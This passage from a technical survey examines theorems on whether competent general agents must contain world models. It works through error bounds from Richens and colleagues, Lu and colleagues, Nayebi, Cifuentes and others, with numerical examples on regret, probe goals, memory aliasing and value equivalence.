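An optimal agent's estimate is within 1/m of P, so 100 attempts guarantee an error of at most 0.01. This takes a depth of 201, instead of 5,000 under the general bound. At a depth of 5,001 with δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, the general bound is 0.011, while the constants in the second proof give about 0.002. The general bound is also loose at high failure rates. In the example with ten attempts and δ = 0.5, it allows an error of 0.2, twice the largest error that can occur.

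### Rare transitions

The last column of the table shows a weakness that Richens and colleagues point out. At a depth of 50, the bound for P = 0.001 is about six times P, and it falls below P only at a depth of about 2,000. This is partly due to the probe goals. With up to 692 attempts, the most likely outcome for such a transition is no success, so an optimal agent starts with action a for every k, as it would if the transition were impossible.

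Other goals, with a depth of at most 21, can detect rare transitions at much smaller depths. Suppose the evaluator already knows of a transition with a chance of 0.5. The agent can choose between achieving the rare transition once and achieving the known one ten times in a row, which has a chance of 1 in 1,024. If an optimal agent prefers the rare transition to ten in a row but prefers nine in a row to the rare transition, then the rare transition's chance, P, lies between 1/1,024 and 1/512. The theorem assumes competence at every goal up to depth n, so its premise implies more about rare transitions than its bound does. But this holds only if failure is measured relative to the best possible chance of success. Even the best agent succeeds at these goals only about once in a thousand tries, so choosing the wrong option hardly changes the absolute chance.

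### Agents that plan only one step ahead

At depth 1, the general bound gives no information. Theorem 2, which covers agents that are optimal only at next-step goals, confirms that this is a real limit.

The proof uses environments in which every action has the same effect, so any choice is optimal. Any choices the evaluator observes are therefore consistent with such an environment, and the probability of moving from s to s′ in it can be any number from 0 to 1.

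The choices still rank the actions, since an optimal agent picks a over b to reach s′ only if a is at least as likely as b to lead there. But the ranking doesn't determine the probabilities. Longer goals reveal more about the probabilities because the evaluator can set the odds by changing k or the number of successes in a row. A single attempt, at a depth of 3, is enough to show whether P is above one half.

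### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested recovery in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results. They trained the agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each length of training. To recover the model, they used a simpler procedure with weaker guarantees, in which the agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. If the probability of success, P, is 0.8, for instance, 50 successes in a row are about as likely as 7 failures in a row, so the point at which the agent switches from one choice to the other reveals P.

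Every agent failed completely on some goals at every depth tested, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and Theorem 1 guaranteed nothing. Recovery still worked on average. With 10,000 steps of training, the mean error fell from 0.066 at a depth of 10 to 0.034 at 50 and 0.031 at 600. With 500 steps, it fell only from 0.171 at a depth of 10 to 0.155 at 600. Agents with more training could also handle deeper goals at a low average failure rate, and the mean error fell roughly as one over the square root of the depth they could handle.

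These agents had an explicit model inside them. They estimated the transition probabilities from their training and planned with the result, although the recovery procedure used only their choices. If 10,000 random steps are spread evenly, each pair of state and action comes up about 100 times. The observed frequency of an outcome with a chance of 0.2 is then typically off by about 0.03, which is close to the error in the recovered model. This suggests that the procedure recovered the agents' own models almost perfectly, and that most of the remaining error came from their limited training. Richens and colleagues also show theoretically that if an agent is nearly optimal according to its own model, the same procedure recovers that model with the same error bound. The experiment therefore tests whether an evaluator can extract a model from behaviour, not whether an agent built without a model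 acquires one.

### Guarantees for single transitions

Any agent in a large environment is likely to have a worst-case failure rate of 1, because one badly understood transition is enough to cause it. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore seek a separate guarantee for each transition. For each one, they use goals whose highest achievable probability of success depends only on that transition's probability, and they require a low failure rate only on those goals.

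Their probes also consist of m attempts, but the agent chooses between exactly r successes and exactly r + 1. An optimal agent switches when r + 1 reaches P(m + 1). For a failure rate below 0.5, the error is at most

1/(2(m + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ).

With m = 50, δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, this bound is 0.044. In the older bound, from Richens and colleagues, n is the number of sub-goals, and 50 attempts need 101 of them, which gives 0.075. Lu and colleagues put the same number into both formulas in their own comparisons. With n = 50, the older bound comes out as 0.106, about 1.4 times its correct value.

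The new bound also has a floor, which is 0.031 when δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, and beyond about 240 attempts the older bound is better. The floor comes from the new probes, which compare exactly r successes with exactly r + 1. Near the switching point, these outcomes are almost equally likely however many attempts there are, so the agent can switch at a frequency about 0.026 away from P without exceeding its failure rate. In the older probes, the gap in probability between "at most k" and "more than k" widens as the number of attempts grows, so the same wrong belief raises the failure rate more.

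The algorithm needs the true value of P, or a good estimate from a simulator or recorded data, to decide which transitions get the guarantee. Each of the agent's choices gives an upper or lower limit that P must satisfy if the failure rate is at most δ. The algorithm certifies the transition if the agent switches at some point and P satisfies all the limits. But an evaluator who already knows P could calculate the estimate's exact error without any theorem. The method adds a map of the transitions that the agent understands, and Lu and colleagues present it mainly as that. The check uses only the agent's opening actions, so an agent that always chose the better option and then failed to carry it out would still pass. A certificate is therefore evidence about what the agent's choices imply, not about how often it succeeds.

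In their main test, which again used 20 states and 5 actions, the agents had learned from 4,000 random steps. With δ = 0.1, 46% of the transitions tested passed at 25 attempts and 25% at 400. With δ = 0.01, 26% passed at 25 attempts and 3% at 400. Certified transitions had smaller errors than the rest, which is expected because the filter uses the true answer. Lu and colleagues also built a maze with 625 states. When they placed a key and a door where the transitions had passed, the agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door. When they placed a pen and paper where transitions had failed, it often got stuck in loops. The maze is more an illustration of the method than a test of it, because they chose the positions to fit the certificates.

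They also argue that an evaluator needs outside evidence that the agent is competent. An agent that wrongly acts as if P were 0.9 makes the same choices as a competent agent in a world where P is 0.9, so the evaluator can't tell them apart by their choices alone. Theorem 1 avoids the problem by assuming that the agent succeeds in the real environment.

### Whether depth can make up for failure

Richens and colleagues conclude that for any δ below 1, an evaluator can recover an arbitrarily accurate model if n is large enough. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, describes the error as shrinking with depth "even for agents that usually fail". Both statements require δ to stay fixed as n grows, and Lu and colleagues argue that real agents cannot keep it fixed.

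If an agent without memory is not optimal, then for every δ below 1 there is some goal on which its failure rate exceeds δ. The proof starts with a goal on which the agent's chance of success falls short of the best possible by a fraction γ. The new goal is to achieve this one N times, returning to the start in between. The agent's chance is then at most (1 − γ)ᴺ times the best possible. With γ = 0.01, 69 repetitions bring it below half the best possible.

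This argument assumes that the agent behaves the same way on every repetition as it did on the single goal. But the agent receives the whole goal as an input, so it could act differently when the goal is longer. The conclusion still holds, for a simpler reason. If the goal is to take action a in some state and later take a different action b in the same state, a deterministic agent without memory always fails, because it does the same thing each time it is in that state. An agent with memory can succeed with certainty. Every agent of the kind Lu and colleagues consider therefore has a failure rate of 1 at a depth of 2.

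The result need not hold for agents with memory. For example, an agent that makes one poor choice on one goal and is optimal on all others is not optimal overall, but its failure rate stays the same at every depth. Theorem 1 therefore applies to some agents that are not optimal. It also requires a low failure rate only on the probe goals, so an agent could meet its condition while failing at many other goals.

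For a more typical agent, errors accumulate. Suppose its chance of completing each sub-goal is 1% below the best possible, and missing one means failing the whole goal. At depth n, its chance of achieving the goal is only 0.99ⁿ of the best possible, so its failure rate rises with n. For P = 0.5, the bound in Theorem 1 is then lowest at a depth of about 100, where it is 0.12. At a depth of 1,000 it exceeds 1 and is useless. In general, if the shortfall per sub-goal is γ, the best depth is about 1/γ and the lowest bound is about √(2eP(1 − P)γ), where e is about 2.718. For P = 0.5, a shortfall of 0.01% gives a bound of 0.012. The shortfall must be 100 times smaller for the bound to be ten times smaller, the same square-root relation as for the gain of the linear-quadratic regulator.

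Greater depth therefore cannot compensate for any failure rate in an agent of this kind, because it also raises that rate. An agent that chooses the right option and then slips while carrying it out may still reveal an accurate model, but Theorem 1 doesn't guarantee it.

### Probe goals and ordinary goals

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, object that the goals in Theorem 1 feel unnatural and that succeeding at them amounts to modelling the transition probabilities. They describe the probes accurately. Choosing between "at most 3 successes in 10" and "more than 3" is nearly the same as stating whether P is above about one third, so an agent that chooses well for every k has in effect stated P. The probes are also less simple than they sound, since a probe with 24 attempts, written out as an either-or goal,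 lists about 16.8 million sequences of successes and failures.

The step from the theorem's premise to its conclusion is therefore short, but it still has some content, because the premise concerns success in the world and the bound shows how much error in the recovered model a given failure rate allows. The result is more informative about an agent that handles such goals without having practised them, since it must have obtained the odds some other way. Richens and colleagues anticipate this objection, replying that the proof needs only n goals and that many other sets of tasks are probably sufficient. But the proof needs those goals for each transition, and whether more ordinary tasks would be enough depends on the tasks.

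Harwood and colleagues start with a standard kind of goal, a single reward that depends on the state and adds up over time. They consider the single best policy for that reward and assume that every environment is equally likely beforehand. If there are S states and A actions, learning the policy gives exactly S·log₂A bits of information about the environment. This is because swapping the effects of two actions turns an environment where one policy is best into an environment where another is, so each of the Aˢ policies is best in an equal share of environments. With 20 states and 5 actions, the policy gives 46 bits, while the full table of transitions has 1,900 independent numbers. An agent that follows the best policy for one ordinary goal must therefore contain some information about its world, but very little of a complete model.

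The theorem requires an exactly optimal policy. A simple example shows how much information remains when the policy is only near-optimal. An agent chooses once between two actions, whose unknown chances of reaching the target are independent and uniformly distributed from 0 to 1. If the agent is optimal, its choice rules out half of the possible pairs of chances, which gives 1 bit of information about them. If its chance of success may be up to 0.1 below the best, its choice rules out about 40% of the pairs and gives 0.75 bits. With a permitted shortfall of 0.5, it gives only 0.19 bits. The information falls gradually as the permitted shortfall grows, and reaches zero only when the shortfall can be as large as 1.

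Using many ordinary rewards instead of one does not always recover the model. Batra (2026), in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, supposes that an observer knows the optimal actions for every reward of a given type. If the rewards depend on the state and the action, different transition probabilities can still produce the same optimal actions. Rewards that depend only on the state reveal less. Rewards that depend on the state, the action and the next state can usually identify the transition probabilities, except in some states where the agent has only one action. Such a reward can be given for one particular transition, much like a bet on it. Batra assumes exact optimality, so a near-optimal version would need further work.

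Another response is to claim only that agents must have a partial world model, one that predicts the results of relevant actions and may leave out everything else. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) proves this for agents that achieve a general kind of intent. An intent is an outcome that a robot intends from an action, and the general kind makes sense whatever the current task. The paper studies robots that carry out instructions such as picking up a red block. Such tasks are closer to what people ask of robots, although the proof still expresses them in the temporal logic that Richens and colleagues use. Khetarpal and colleagues also used a language model as a partial model in simulated tabletop tasks. Restricting the search to actions that were likely to work led to higher rewards than searching with a full model.

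None of these results shows how an agent uses the information, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge for their own theorem. An agent could pass every probe by consulting a stored list of switching points that it uses for nothing else. Richens and colleagues still conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. The theorem supports this conclusion in the sense that the policy of any such agent must contain the information, however the agent was trained, but it gives no reason to think that an agent with a separate, explicit model would perform better.

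The procedure can also miss knowledge that an agent has. If an agent predicts transitions well but plans badly, its choices may violate the assumed bound on its failure rate, and the recovered probabilities can then be wrong even though the agent's own are right. Methods that examine the agent's internal activity might still find the model. But they need access to that activity, and researchers must fit them to each agent, whereas the probe goals need only the agent's choices.

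## Average regret, randomised policies and partial observation

The theorem of Richens and colleagues covers an agent that sees the full state, never acts at random and keeps its failure rate low on every probe goal. Aran Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* allows the agent to choose actions at random and, in some of its theorems, to see only part of the environment. It requires low regret only on average over a chosen set of tests. Regret is still measured relative to the best achievable chance of success.

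### The betting identity

Each of Nayebi's results turns a prediction into a bet. An event has some probability of happening, and the agent bets for it or against it. The margin m is the distance between that probability and one half. The better bet wins with probability ½ + m and the worse one with probability ½ − m. If the agent makes the worse bet with probability w, its chance of winning is

(1 − w)(½ + m) + w(½ − m) = ½ + m − 2mw.

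This is 2mw below the best chance. Dividing by the best chance, ½ + m, gives

regret = w · 4m/(1 + 2m).

Regret is therefore the probability of the wrong bet times a factor that grows with the margin. The table shows how often an agent with a regret of 0.02 can make the wrong bet.

| Margin | Chance that the better bet wins | Factor | Wrong bets possible at a regret of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.039 | 51% |
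| 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 11% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 3% |
| 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 2.1% |

When the two outcomes are almost equally likely, low regret hardly restricts which bet the agent makes. At a margin of 0.005, it could make the worse bet every time and still have low regret.

Averaging the identity over many tests limits the share of bets that are wrong and have a margin of at least some cut-off γ. That share is at most the average regret divided by c(γ) = 4γ/(1 + 2γ), the factor at margin γ. With an average regret of 0.02 and γ = 0.25, the limit is 3% of all bets. If only 30% of the tests have a margin that large, the agent can be wrong on up to 10% of those.

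Average regret also doesn't show where the mistakes fall. The agent in this example could make the wrong bet every time on one kind of test, as long as that kind makes up no more than 3% of the total and has a margin of 0.25. The choice of tests matters too, because if one answer is nearly always right, an agent that always gives it has low regret, like the heating controller stuck on low. Nayebi therefore assumes that the tests include a reasonable share of confident cases on each side.

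### Transition probabilities from an average

For environments that the agent sees in full, Nayebi uses almost the same probes as Richens and colleagues. The agent bets on whether an action will lead to a certain next state at most k times in N attempts, or more than k times. The evaluator records the probability that the agent chooses "more than k" for each k from 0 to N. To estimate the transition probability P, the evaluator adds up these probabilities, subtracts one half from the total and divides the result by N.

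Because the method uses the agent's choice probabilities, it also works for agents that randomise. With P = 0.3 and N = 10, an optimal agent chooses "more than k" for k = 0, 1 and 2, so the sum is 3 and the estimate is 0.25, within 1/N of the truth. An agent that chose "more than 2" 60% of the time and "more than 3" 40% of the time would give the same sum, because its two errors cancel.

Suppose the agent's average regret over all combinations of state, action, next state and k is at most δ̄. The average error of the estimates is then at most

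2t · (average of √(P(1 − P)/N)) + δ̄/c(γ) + a term of order 1/N,

where t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)) and the evaluator can choose any γ between 0 and ½. The first term comes from values of k near the median, where the two options are almost equally likely and regret does not constrain the choice. The second comes from wrong bets elsewhere.

More attempts shrink the first term but not the second, which is always larger than δ̄. An agent with an average regret of 0.02 could fail completely on 2% of the probes at every depth, so deeper goals can't remove the error. In the worst-case theorem, by contrast, the error goes to zero as goals get deeper if the failure rate stays fixed.

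This second term is large compared with the transition probabilities. Suppose there are 20 states, each action has five equally likely results, and N = 100. With γ = 0.25 and δ̄ = 0.02, the first two terms are 0.035 and 0.03. The probabilities of the 20 possible next states add up to 1, so they average 0.05, and a model that set them all to zero would have an average error of only 0.05. An agent that bet as if no transition ever happened would have an average regret of at most about 0.05 on these probes. In an environment with 1,000 states, the same agent's regret would be about 0.001. Average regret is therefore informative only when it is well below one divided by the number of states, unless the evaluator concentrates the probes on transitions that occur.

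Nayebi shows that the probabilities recovered from an agent's bets approximate what would happen if someone forced an action, provided that the environment's transitions can be read causally. Nayebi also shows that even perfect bets do not determine what would have happened under a different action. For example, two machines might each flip a hidden fair coin and have two buttons, A and B. On the first machine, both buttons show the result. On the second, A shows the result and B shows its opposite. Either button gives heads half the time on both machines, so an optimal agent bets identically on them. Yet if someone presses A and gets heads, pressing B instead would have given heads on the first machine and tails on the second.

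### Predictions when part of the world is hidden

An agent that sees only part of the state has to rely on its history, the record of its observations and actions. Different hidden mechanisms can produce the same observations, so Nayebi no longer tries to recover transition probabilities between hidden states. A test instead consists of a fixed sequence of actions and a set of possible observation sequences. The agent bets on whether the observations will fall in that set if someone carries out the actions. The betting identity gives the same limit on wrong bets for these tests.

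This regret compares the agent with the best bettor who has the same history, so it does not count losses that come from hidden information itself. Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability*, calculate those losses separately. They compare the best agent that sees only observations with one that sees the full state. Hidden information costs nothing if a single action is best in every state that fits the observations, even if the agent has no idea which state it is in. With two actions, let d be the difference in cost between them in the true state. The unavoidable loss is then

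½ (average of |d| − |average of d|).

Suppose two states are equally likely, one action is better by 1 in the first state, and the other is better by 0.2 in the second. The average absolute value of d is 0.6 and the absolute value of its average is 0.4, so the loss is half the difference, 0.1. If the same action were better in both states, the two values would be equal and the loss would be zero.

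### From single bets to probabilities

A single even-money bet shows only which outcome the agent treats as likelier. Nayebi proves that this limits what can be recovered even when the agent is optimal and the evaluator can pose every possible test. The proof uses a hidden state that is fixed at the start. Whatever the agent does, it will see 0 at every later step with probability r, and 1 at every later step otherwise. If r is above one half, the best bet is to back events that include the all-zero sequence and oppose the others. An optimal agent therefore makes the same bets whether r is 0.6 or 0.9.

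Varying the odds solves this problem. The agent chooses between betting on the event and taking a lottery ticket that wins with a known probability λ. An optimal agent takes the ticket only if λ is higher than the event's probability p. The evaluator offers K tickets with evenly spaced values of λ and estimates p as the fraction of choices in which the agent bets on the event. The frost precaution with a random price was a bet of this kind, described in the discussion of Wentworth's repair.

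Nayebi proves that the mean-square error of the estimates is at most

2δ̄ + 1/(4K²),

where δ̄ is the average regret over histories, tests and tickets. With ten tickets and an average regret of 0.01, this is 0.02 + 0.0025 = 0.0225, so the root-mean-square error can be up to 0.15. With a single ticket at λ = ½, even an optimal agent gets a bound of 0.5, which is no better than guessing one half every time.

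More tickets help little once the regret term dominates. With a hundred tickets at the same regret, the bound is still 0.14, and lowering it to 0.05 would require a regret of about 0.0012. As with the frost forecasts, an agent whose belief is wrong by e loses only about e²/2 on average, so an agent with regret δ̄ can have a belief that is wrong by about √(2δ̄). The possible error is largest when p is close to 1. At p = 0.5, a relative regret of 0.01 allows an error of at most about 0.11.

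One of Nayebi's theorems also recovers rules for updating predictions. It assumes that the probabilities of a few core tests determine all the others linearly, so that a fixed matrix for each pair of action and observation updates them. The evaluator estimates the core probabilities after several histories and solves for the matrices. This works only when regret is very low. With five core tests, two actions, two observations, and five histories as distinct as if each made a different core test certain and the others impossible, the theorem applies only if the average regret is below about 0.001. Guaranteeing an error of about 0.01 in a typical matrix entry requires an average regret of five in a million or less.

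### What memory must keep apart

The same identity limits aliasing, in which two histories that end in the same observation lead to the same memory state. Nayebi defines an agent's memory as whatever function of its history determines its bets, so the agent must bet identically after both histories. Suppose a test's event has a probability of at least ½ + γ after the first history and at most ½ − γ after the second. If the agent bets for the event with probability q, it bets on the less likely outcome with probability 1 − q after the first history and q after the second. These probabilities average ½ for any q, so the agent's average regret on the test is at least c(γ)/2.

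A delivery robot works in a hotel where every corridor looks the same. Turning left leads to the kitchen with probability 0.9 on the second floor and 0.1 on the third. If the robot forgets which floor it is on, its average regret on bets about the kitchen is at least 0.44.

Over a whole set of tests, the necessary regret is c(γ)/2 times the probability that a randomly drawn pair of histories and a randomly drawn test form such a case. With γ = 0.25 and a probability of 0.1%, the necessary regret is only 0.0003. An agent with an average regret of 1% can therefore confuse those histories without contradicting the theorem, and could do so in up to 3% of cases. The near-optimal version of Wentworth's repair depends in the same way on how rare such cases are.

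The theorem gives no reason to separate histories that call for the same bet. If an event has probability 0.6 after one history and 0.95 after another, an agent can merge them without losing any even-money bet. Meng and colleagues give a more practical example of how little a memory can hold. An agent chooses between two actions, each of which lands an object at an uncertain point on a plane, and the cost is the squared distance from a goal. For a goal g, the expected cost of an action is

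(average squared distance of the landing point from the origin) − 2g · (average landing point) + |g|².

The last term is the same for both actions, so the agent can find the better action for any goal from three numbers: the difference in the average squared distances and the two coordinates of the difference in the average landing points. It doesn't need to work out the hidden state. Meng and colleagues prove that three is the minimum for representations that give the cost difference through a product of this kind, if the histories and goals vary enough. A memory that only had to pick the better action might need less.

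They also prove a guarantee in the other direction, from memory to performance. If the stored numbers are slightly wrong, the agent makes a different choice only when the error in the estimated cost difference is at least as large as the true difference, so the extra cost is at most the average size of that error. An approximate memory is therefore enough for near-optimal choices, and the aliasing theorem shows which distinctions it must keep.

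### Modules, regimes and matching memories

Nayebi derives three corollaries about more specific structures. One concerns tests that fall into separate blocks, such as navigation and speech. If a block makes up a share p of the tests, the probability of harmful aliasing within it is at most 2δ̄/(p·c(γ)). With an average regret of δ̄ = 0.01 and γ = 0.25, this bound is 6% for a block with 50% of the tests and 60% for a block with 5%. For blocks with less than 3% of the tests, the bound exceeds 1 and so gives no information.

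Nayebi calls this result informational modularity. It holds at any level of regret, but it shows only that memory must keep the distinctions each block needs, not that it keeps them in separate parts. A single code that mixed navigation and speech would satisfy the corollary just as well as two separate stores.

Another corollary covers hidden regimes, which are lasting conditions that change the right answer to the same question. If two regimes call for opposite confident bets on the same question, the probability that the agent's memory confuses them on such a bet is at most 2δ̄/c(γ), again 3% in the example. Nayebi compares variables that track regimes to the bodily and emotional states that influence an animal's behaviour across many tasks, and says the comparison is about functional organisation, not feelings. The bound applies to any stored variable that tells the regimes apart, including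 a plain record of past observations.

The remaining corollary needs much stronger assumptions. It concludes that two agents have the same memory states up to relabelling, so the state of one agent's memory determines the state of the other's. Each memory must allow policies with regret as close to zero as one likes. Each memory must also be minimal, meaning that it merges any two histories that agree on all the confident bets. Whenever two histories do not agree in this way, some test must have confident but opposite answers after them.

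Each of these assumptions matters. At an average regret of 1%, each agent can merge histories in 3% of the cases that matter, and the two agents may merge different ones. Without minimality, one agent can store details that the other discards. If the other keeps only what the confident bets require, the fuller memory determines the leaner one, but not the reverse. If each stores different extra details, neither memory determines the other. The assumption about opposite answers excludes a common case. With γ = 0.25, an event with probability 0.9 after one history and 0.6 after another is a confident bet only after the first. The best bet is the same after both, so even perfect performance on even-money bets doesn't require an agent to distinguish the two histories.

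Nayebi connects this corollary with evidence that neural networks trained on broad tasks develop increasingly similar representations, which also resemble activity in animal brains. The corollary may describe one pressure toward this similarity, but it does not by itself explain it, because large networks usually store far more than a minimal memory would.

### Random policies that reveal less

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, by Santiago Cifuentes, keeps the worst-case failure rate of Richens and colleagues and extends their theorem to agents that act at random. The extension requires a failure rate below one half. An agent that tossed a coin between the two options of every probe would win half the time if it then carried out its choice perfectly. Even if the best agent always won, the coin-tosser's failure rate would be at most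 one half, although it chooses the same way in every environment.

At failure rates below one half, a random policy still makes it harder to locate the point at which the agent switches options. By the betting identity, an agent that never randomises can choose the worse option at a failure rate of 0.2 only if the margin is at most 0.056. An agent that randomises can choose the worse option more often than the better one up to a margin of 0.125. The evaluator looks for the point where the more frequent choice changes, and so must allow for a zone more than twice as wide.

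For N attempts, which take a goal depth of 2N + 1, Cifuentes bounds the error by

√(2P(1 − P)L/N) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)).

With P = 0.5, N = 100 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.079, compared with 0.053 for agents that never randomise. It rises to 0.176 at δ = 0.49. The error still goes to zero as N grows if δ stays fixed, but L goes to infinity as δ approaches one half.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that never randomise. Each goal is a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures, as in the experiment by Richens and colleagues, and has only two lists of sub-goals instead of millions. If the failure rate is below one half, the error shrinks in proportion to (ln N)/N, faster than the 1/√N of the original general bound. However, the guarantee depends on the agent choosing well between options that are extremely unlikely to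 succeed. When P is 0.5, even an optimal agent achieves 100 successes in a row less than once in 10³⁰ tries.

### Goals about states that nobody sees

The extension to hidden states gives the same error bound as for random policies. According to Cifuentes's theorem, an evaluator can recover the transition probabilities from the agent's choices even if every state produces the same observation, so that the agent never knows where it is.

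The explanation lies in the goals. They refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without noticing. They also have no time limit, so acting completely at random after the opening choice is as good as any other strategy, because in a finite environment where every state is reachable the agent will eventually make all the required attempts. The only decision that matters is the opening choice, which is a bet on how often those attempts will succeed. The agent can choose well only if it has information about the transition probability, but the theorem does not show how it could have obtained this from its observations. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if goals rewarded speed, since acting at random would then be a poor strategy.

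If goals refer only to observations, some transition probabilities cannot be recovered. Suppose a machine has two hidden states, and its display shows 0 or 1 with equal probability in both. The display behaves the same whether the machine switches states at every step or once in a thousand steps. An optimal agent doesn't need to know the switching rate, so an evaluator cannot infer the rate from the agent's choices. Cifuentes leaves open which transitions an evaluator could recover from an agent that is optimal only at goals of this kind.

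## How the choice of performance measure decides what structure is forced

In the example of the machine with two hidden states, an agent needs to know how often the machine switches if its goals mention those states, but not if they mention only the display. Other choices about how to score an agent matter just as much as the choice of goals.

### One agent, several scores

Suppose an environment offers 1,000 tasks, and the best possible agent always completes every one. A second agent always completes 990 of them and always fails the other 10, which all depend on a single transition, such as a door opening only after two pushes. The second agent's average regret is 0.01, and its worst-case regret is 1, the largest possible.

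This agent satisfies a rule that average regret must not exceed 0.01, so the rule cannot force an agent to know how the door works. Nor can it force knowledge of any other transition that matters to at most 10 tasks, because an agent could fail those tasks instead. It does force some knowledge of a transition on which 50 tasks depend, because failing all 50 would add 0.05 to average regret.

The agent fails a rule that regret must not exceed 0.01 on any task, and any agent that meets the rule must be able to open the door. But the worst-case theorems imply nothing about what the excluded agent knows, even for the 990 tasks it performs perfectly.

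A different agent might fail each of the 1,000 tasks one time in 100. Its average and worst-case regret are both 0.01, and it must know about the door. The average is the same for both agents, and it also depends on how often each task appears in the test. If a tenth of the test involved the door, the first agent's average regret would rise to 0.1. Scoring each task separately avoids these problems, but the evaluator then has to test every task.

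### Rare goals and distant rewards

Regret can be measured as a difference from the best possible agent's performance or as a proportion of it. Suppose the best possible agent achieves a goal only once in 1,000 tries. An agent that ignores the goal loses 0.001 in success rate, which is within an additive tolerance of 0.01. Under a proportional tolerance of 1%, an agent must succeed at a rate of at least 0.00099, and one that ignores the goal has a regret of 100%. Richens and Everitt use the additive form and Richens and colleagues the proportional one, so their theorems differ in how much they require an agent to know about unlikely events.

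The proportional form is stricter but harder to check. Distinguishing a success rate of 0.001 from one of 0.00099 by counting successes would require about 40 million tries. Detecting an agent that never succeeds is much easier, because a competent agent would have an over 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 5,000 tries.

Many scores also give less weight to later rewards. A discount factor of 0.9 multiplies a reward's weight by 0.9 for each step of delay, so a reward 50 steps away has a weight of 0.005. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the total cannot exceed 10. An agent that plans perfectly for the first 44 steps and then acts arbitrarily loses less than 1% of that maximum. It needs no knowledge of places it can reach only later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the corresponding number is 459 steps.

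This calculation assumes that the score is measured from a single starting state. If regret must be small from every state, the agent has to know what its actions do everywhere, though it still doesn't need to plan far ahead. Many of the goals Richens and colleagues use have no time limit, so events far in the future count in full.

### Outcomes and probabilities

A performance measure can count how often a predictor names the right outcome, or it can score the probabilities the predictor assigns. Maximizing accuracy, like choosing the better side of an even-money bet, requires knowing only which outcome is more likely. A forecaster who always predicts mild weather therefore achieves the best possible accuracy whether the chance of frost is 1% or 40%.

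The logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models, penalizes a predictor by −log₂ of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. If the true chance of frost is 40%, a forecaster who says 1% loses on average about 1.7 bits more per day than one who says 40%. A forecaster therefore has to get the probability roughly right to score well. But the penalty for misjudging rare events is small. A forecaster who gives a 1-in-1,000 event a one-in-a-million chance loses only 0.0085 bits more on average than one who gives the true probability.

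### New goals and new environments

Good performance in one environment can rest on a coincidence. Suppose that in one hospital a patient's ward matches the diagnosis 99% of the time, and that a laboratory test is always right. A program that reads only the ward has a regret of 0.01 compared with one that reads the test. In another hospital, where staff assign patients to two wards at random and the two diagnoses are equally common, the same program is right half the time and its regret is 0.5. A program can therefore have a small regret in the first hospital without any knowledge of the disease, but not in both. The robustness clause of the internal model principle has a similar effect, because it requires zero error for a range of plants.

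An agent that achieves many goals in one environment cannot rely on coincidences that help with only some of them. But it need not know which of two simultaneous changes caused the other. In Richens and colleagues' example, X influences Y, but almost every table of transition probabilities for the two variables fits Y influencing X equally well.

Suppose that on one machine, action a sets X to 0 or 1 with equal probability, and Y then matches X with probability 0.9. On a second machine, a sets Y to 0 or 1 with equal probability, and X then matches Y with probability 0.9. On both machines, X and Y are both 0 with probability 0.45, both 1 with probability 0.45, and each mixed pair has probability 0.05. No goal, however deep, can distinguish the machines, because every policy succeeds equally often on both.

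Now someone jams X at 1. Action a then makes Y equal to 1 with probability 0.9 on the first machine, but only 0.5 on the second, because there Y no longer has any connection with X's value. If another action, b, makes Y equal to 1 with probability 0.7 on both machines, a is best on the first and b on the second. An agent that doesn't know which machine it faces must make the same choice on both, so it loses 0.2 on one of them. Even if it chooses at random, its worst-case regret is at least 0.1. An agent that keeps its regret below 0.1 after such changes must therefore know which variable influences the other.

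The theorems about adapting to new environments and achieving new goals each force some knowledge that the other does not. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting requires strictly more knowledge, which is right for variables that change at the same moment. But Richens and Everitt's agent, which adapts to new environments, has a single task, and the causal model that can be recovered from its choices covers only the variables that affect its reward. An agent with many goals must know about transitions throughout the environment, including those that would not matter for a particular task. Richens and colleagues also note that transition probabilities contain some causal information, and leave open exactly how much causal knowledge their agents need.

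### Models that only get the values right

If the rewards are fixed in advance, a planner can manage with a model that is wrong about most of the world. In reinforcement learning, a value function gives the total future reward an agent can expect from each state. A Bellman update recalculates these values by adding the immediate reward to the discounted average value of the next state. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, 2020) calls two models value equivalent if they produce the same Bellman updates for a given set of policies and a given set of functions.

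For example, suppose an action leads to state A with probability 0.2, to B with probability 0.3 and to C with probability 0.5, and these states are worth 10, 4 and 0. The average value is 3.2. A model that gives A a probability of 0.32 and C a probability of 0.68 also gets 3.2, although it treats B as impossible. A planner that uses this model loses nothing. If B were instead worth 20 and the other states 0, the true average would be 6, but the model would give 0.

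The larger the set of functions, the fewer models remain equivalent to the true one. Suppose an environment has 20 states and 5 actions, so its transition table has 1,900 independent numbers. If the model's rewards are correct and the set of policies includes every choice of action, one value function gives 100 equations, one for each pair of state and action. Each further function adds another 100 as long as the functions are independent, and 19 suitable functions fix the whole table. This helps explain why many goals force so much structure. Each goal has its own value function, which gives the best chance of success from each state, so a model that got the values right for every goal would have to be the true one. An agent can be optimal at next-step goals without a model because choosing correctly requires less than getting the values right.

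A short calculation gives an approximate version of value equivalence. Suppose that updating the model's optimal values with the model gives results within η of updating them with the true environment. Then the model's optimal policy has a regret of at most 2η/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9 and η = 0.01, the regret is at most 0.2, or 2% of the maximum total of 10. So a necessity theorem for fixed rewards that tolerates a regret of 0.2 cannot show that an agent must represent details that such a model leaves out.

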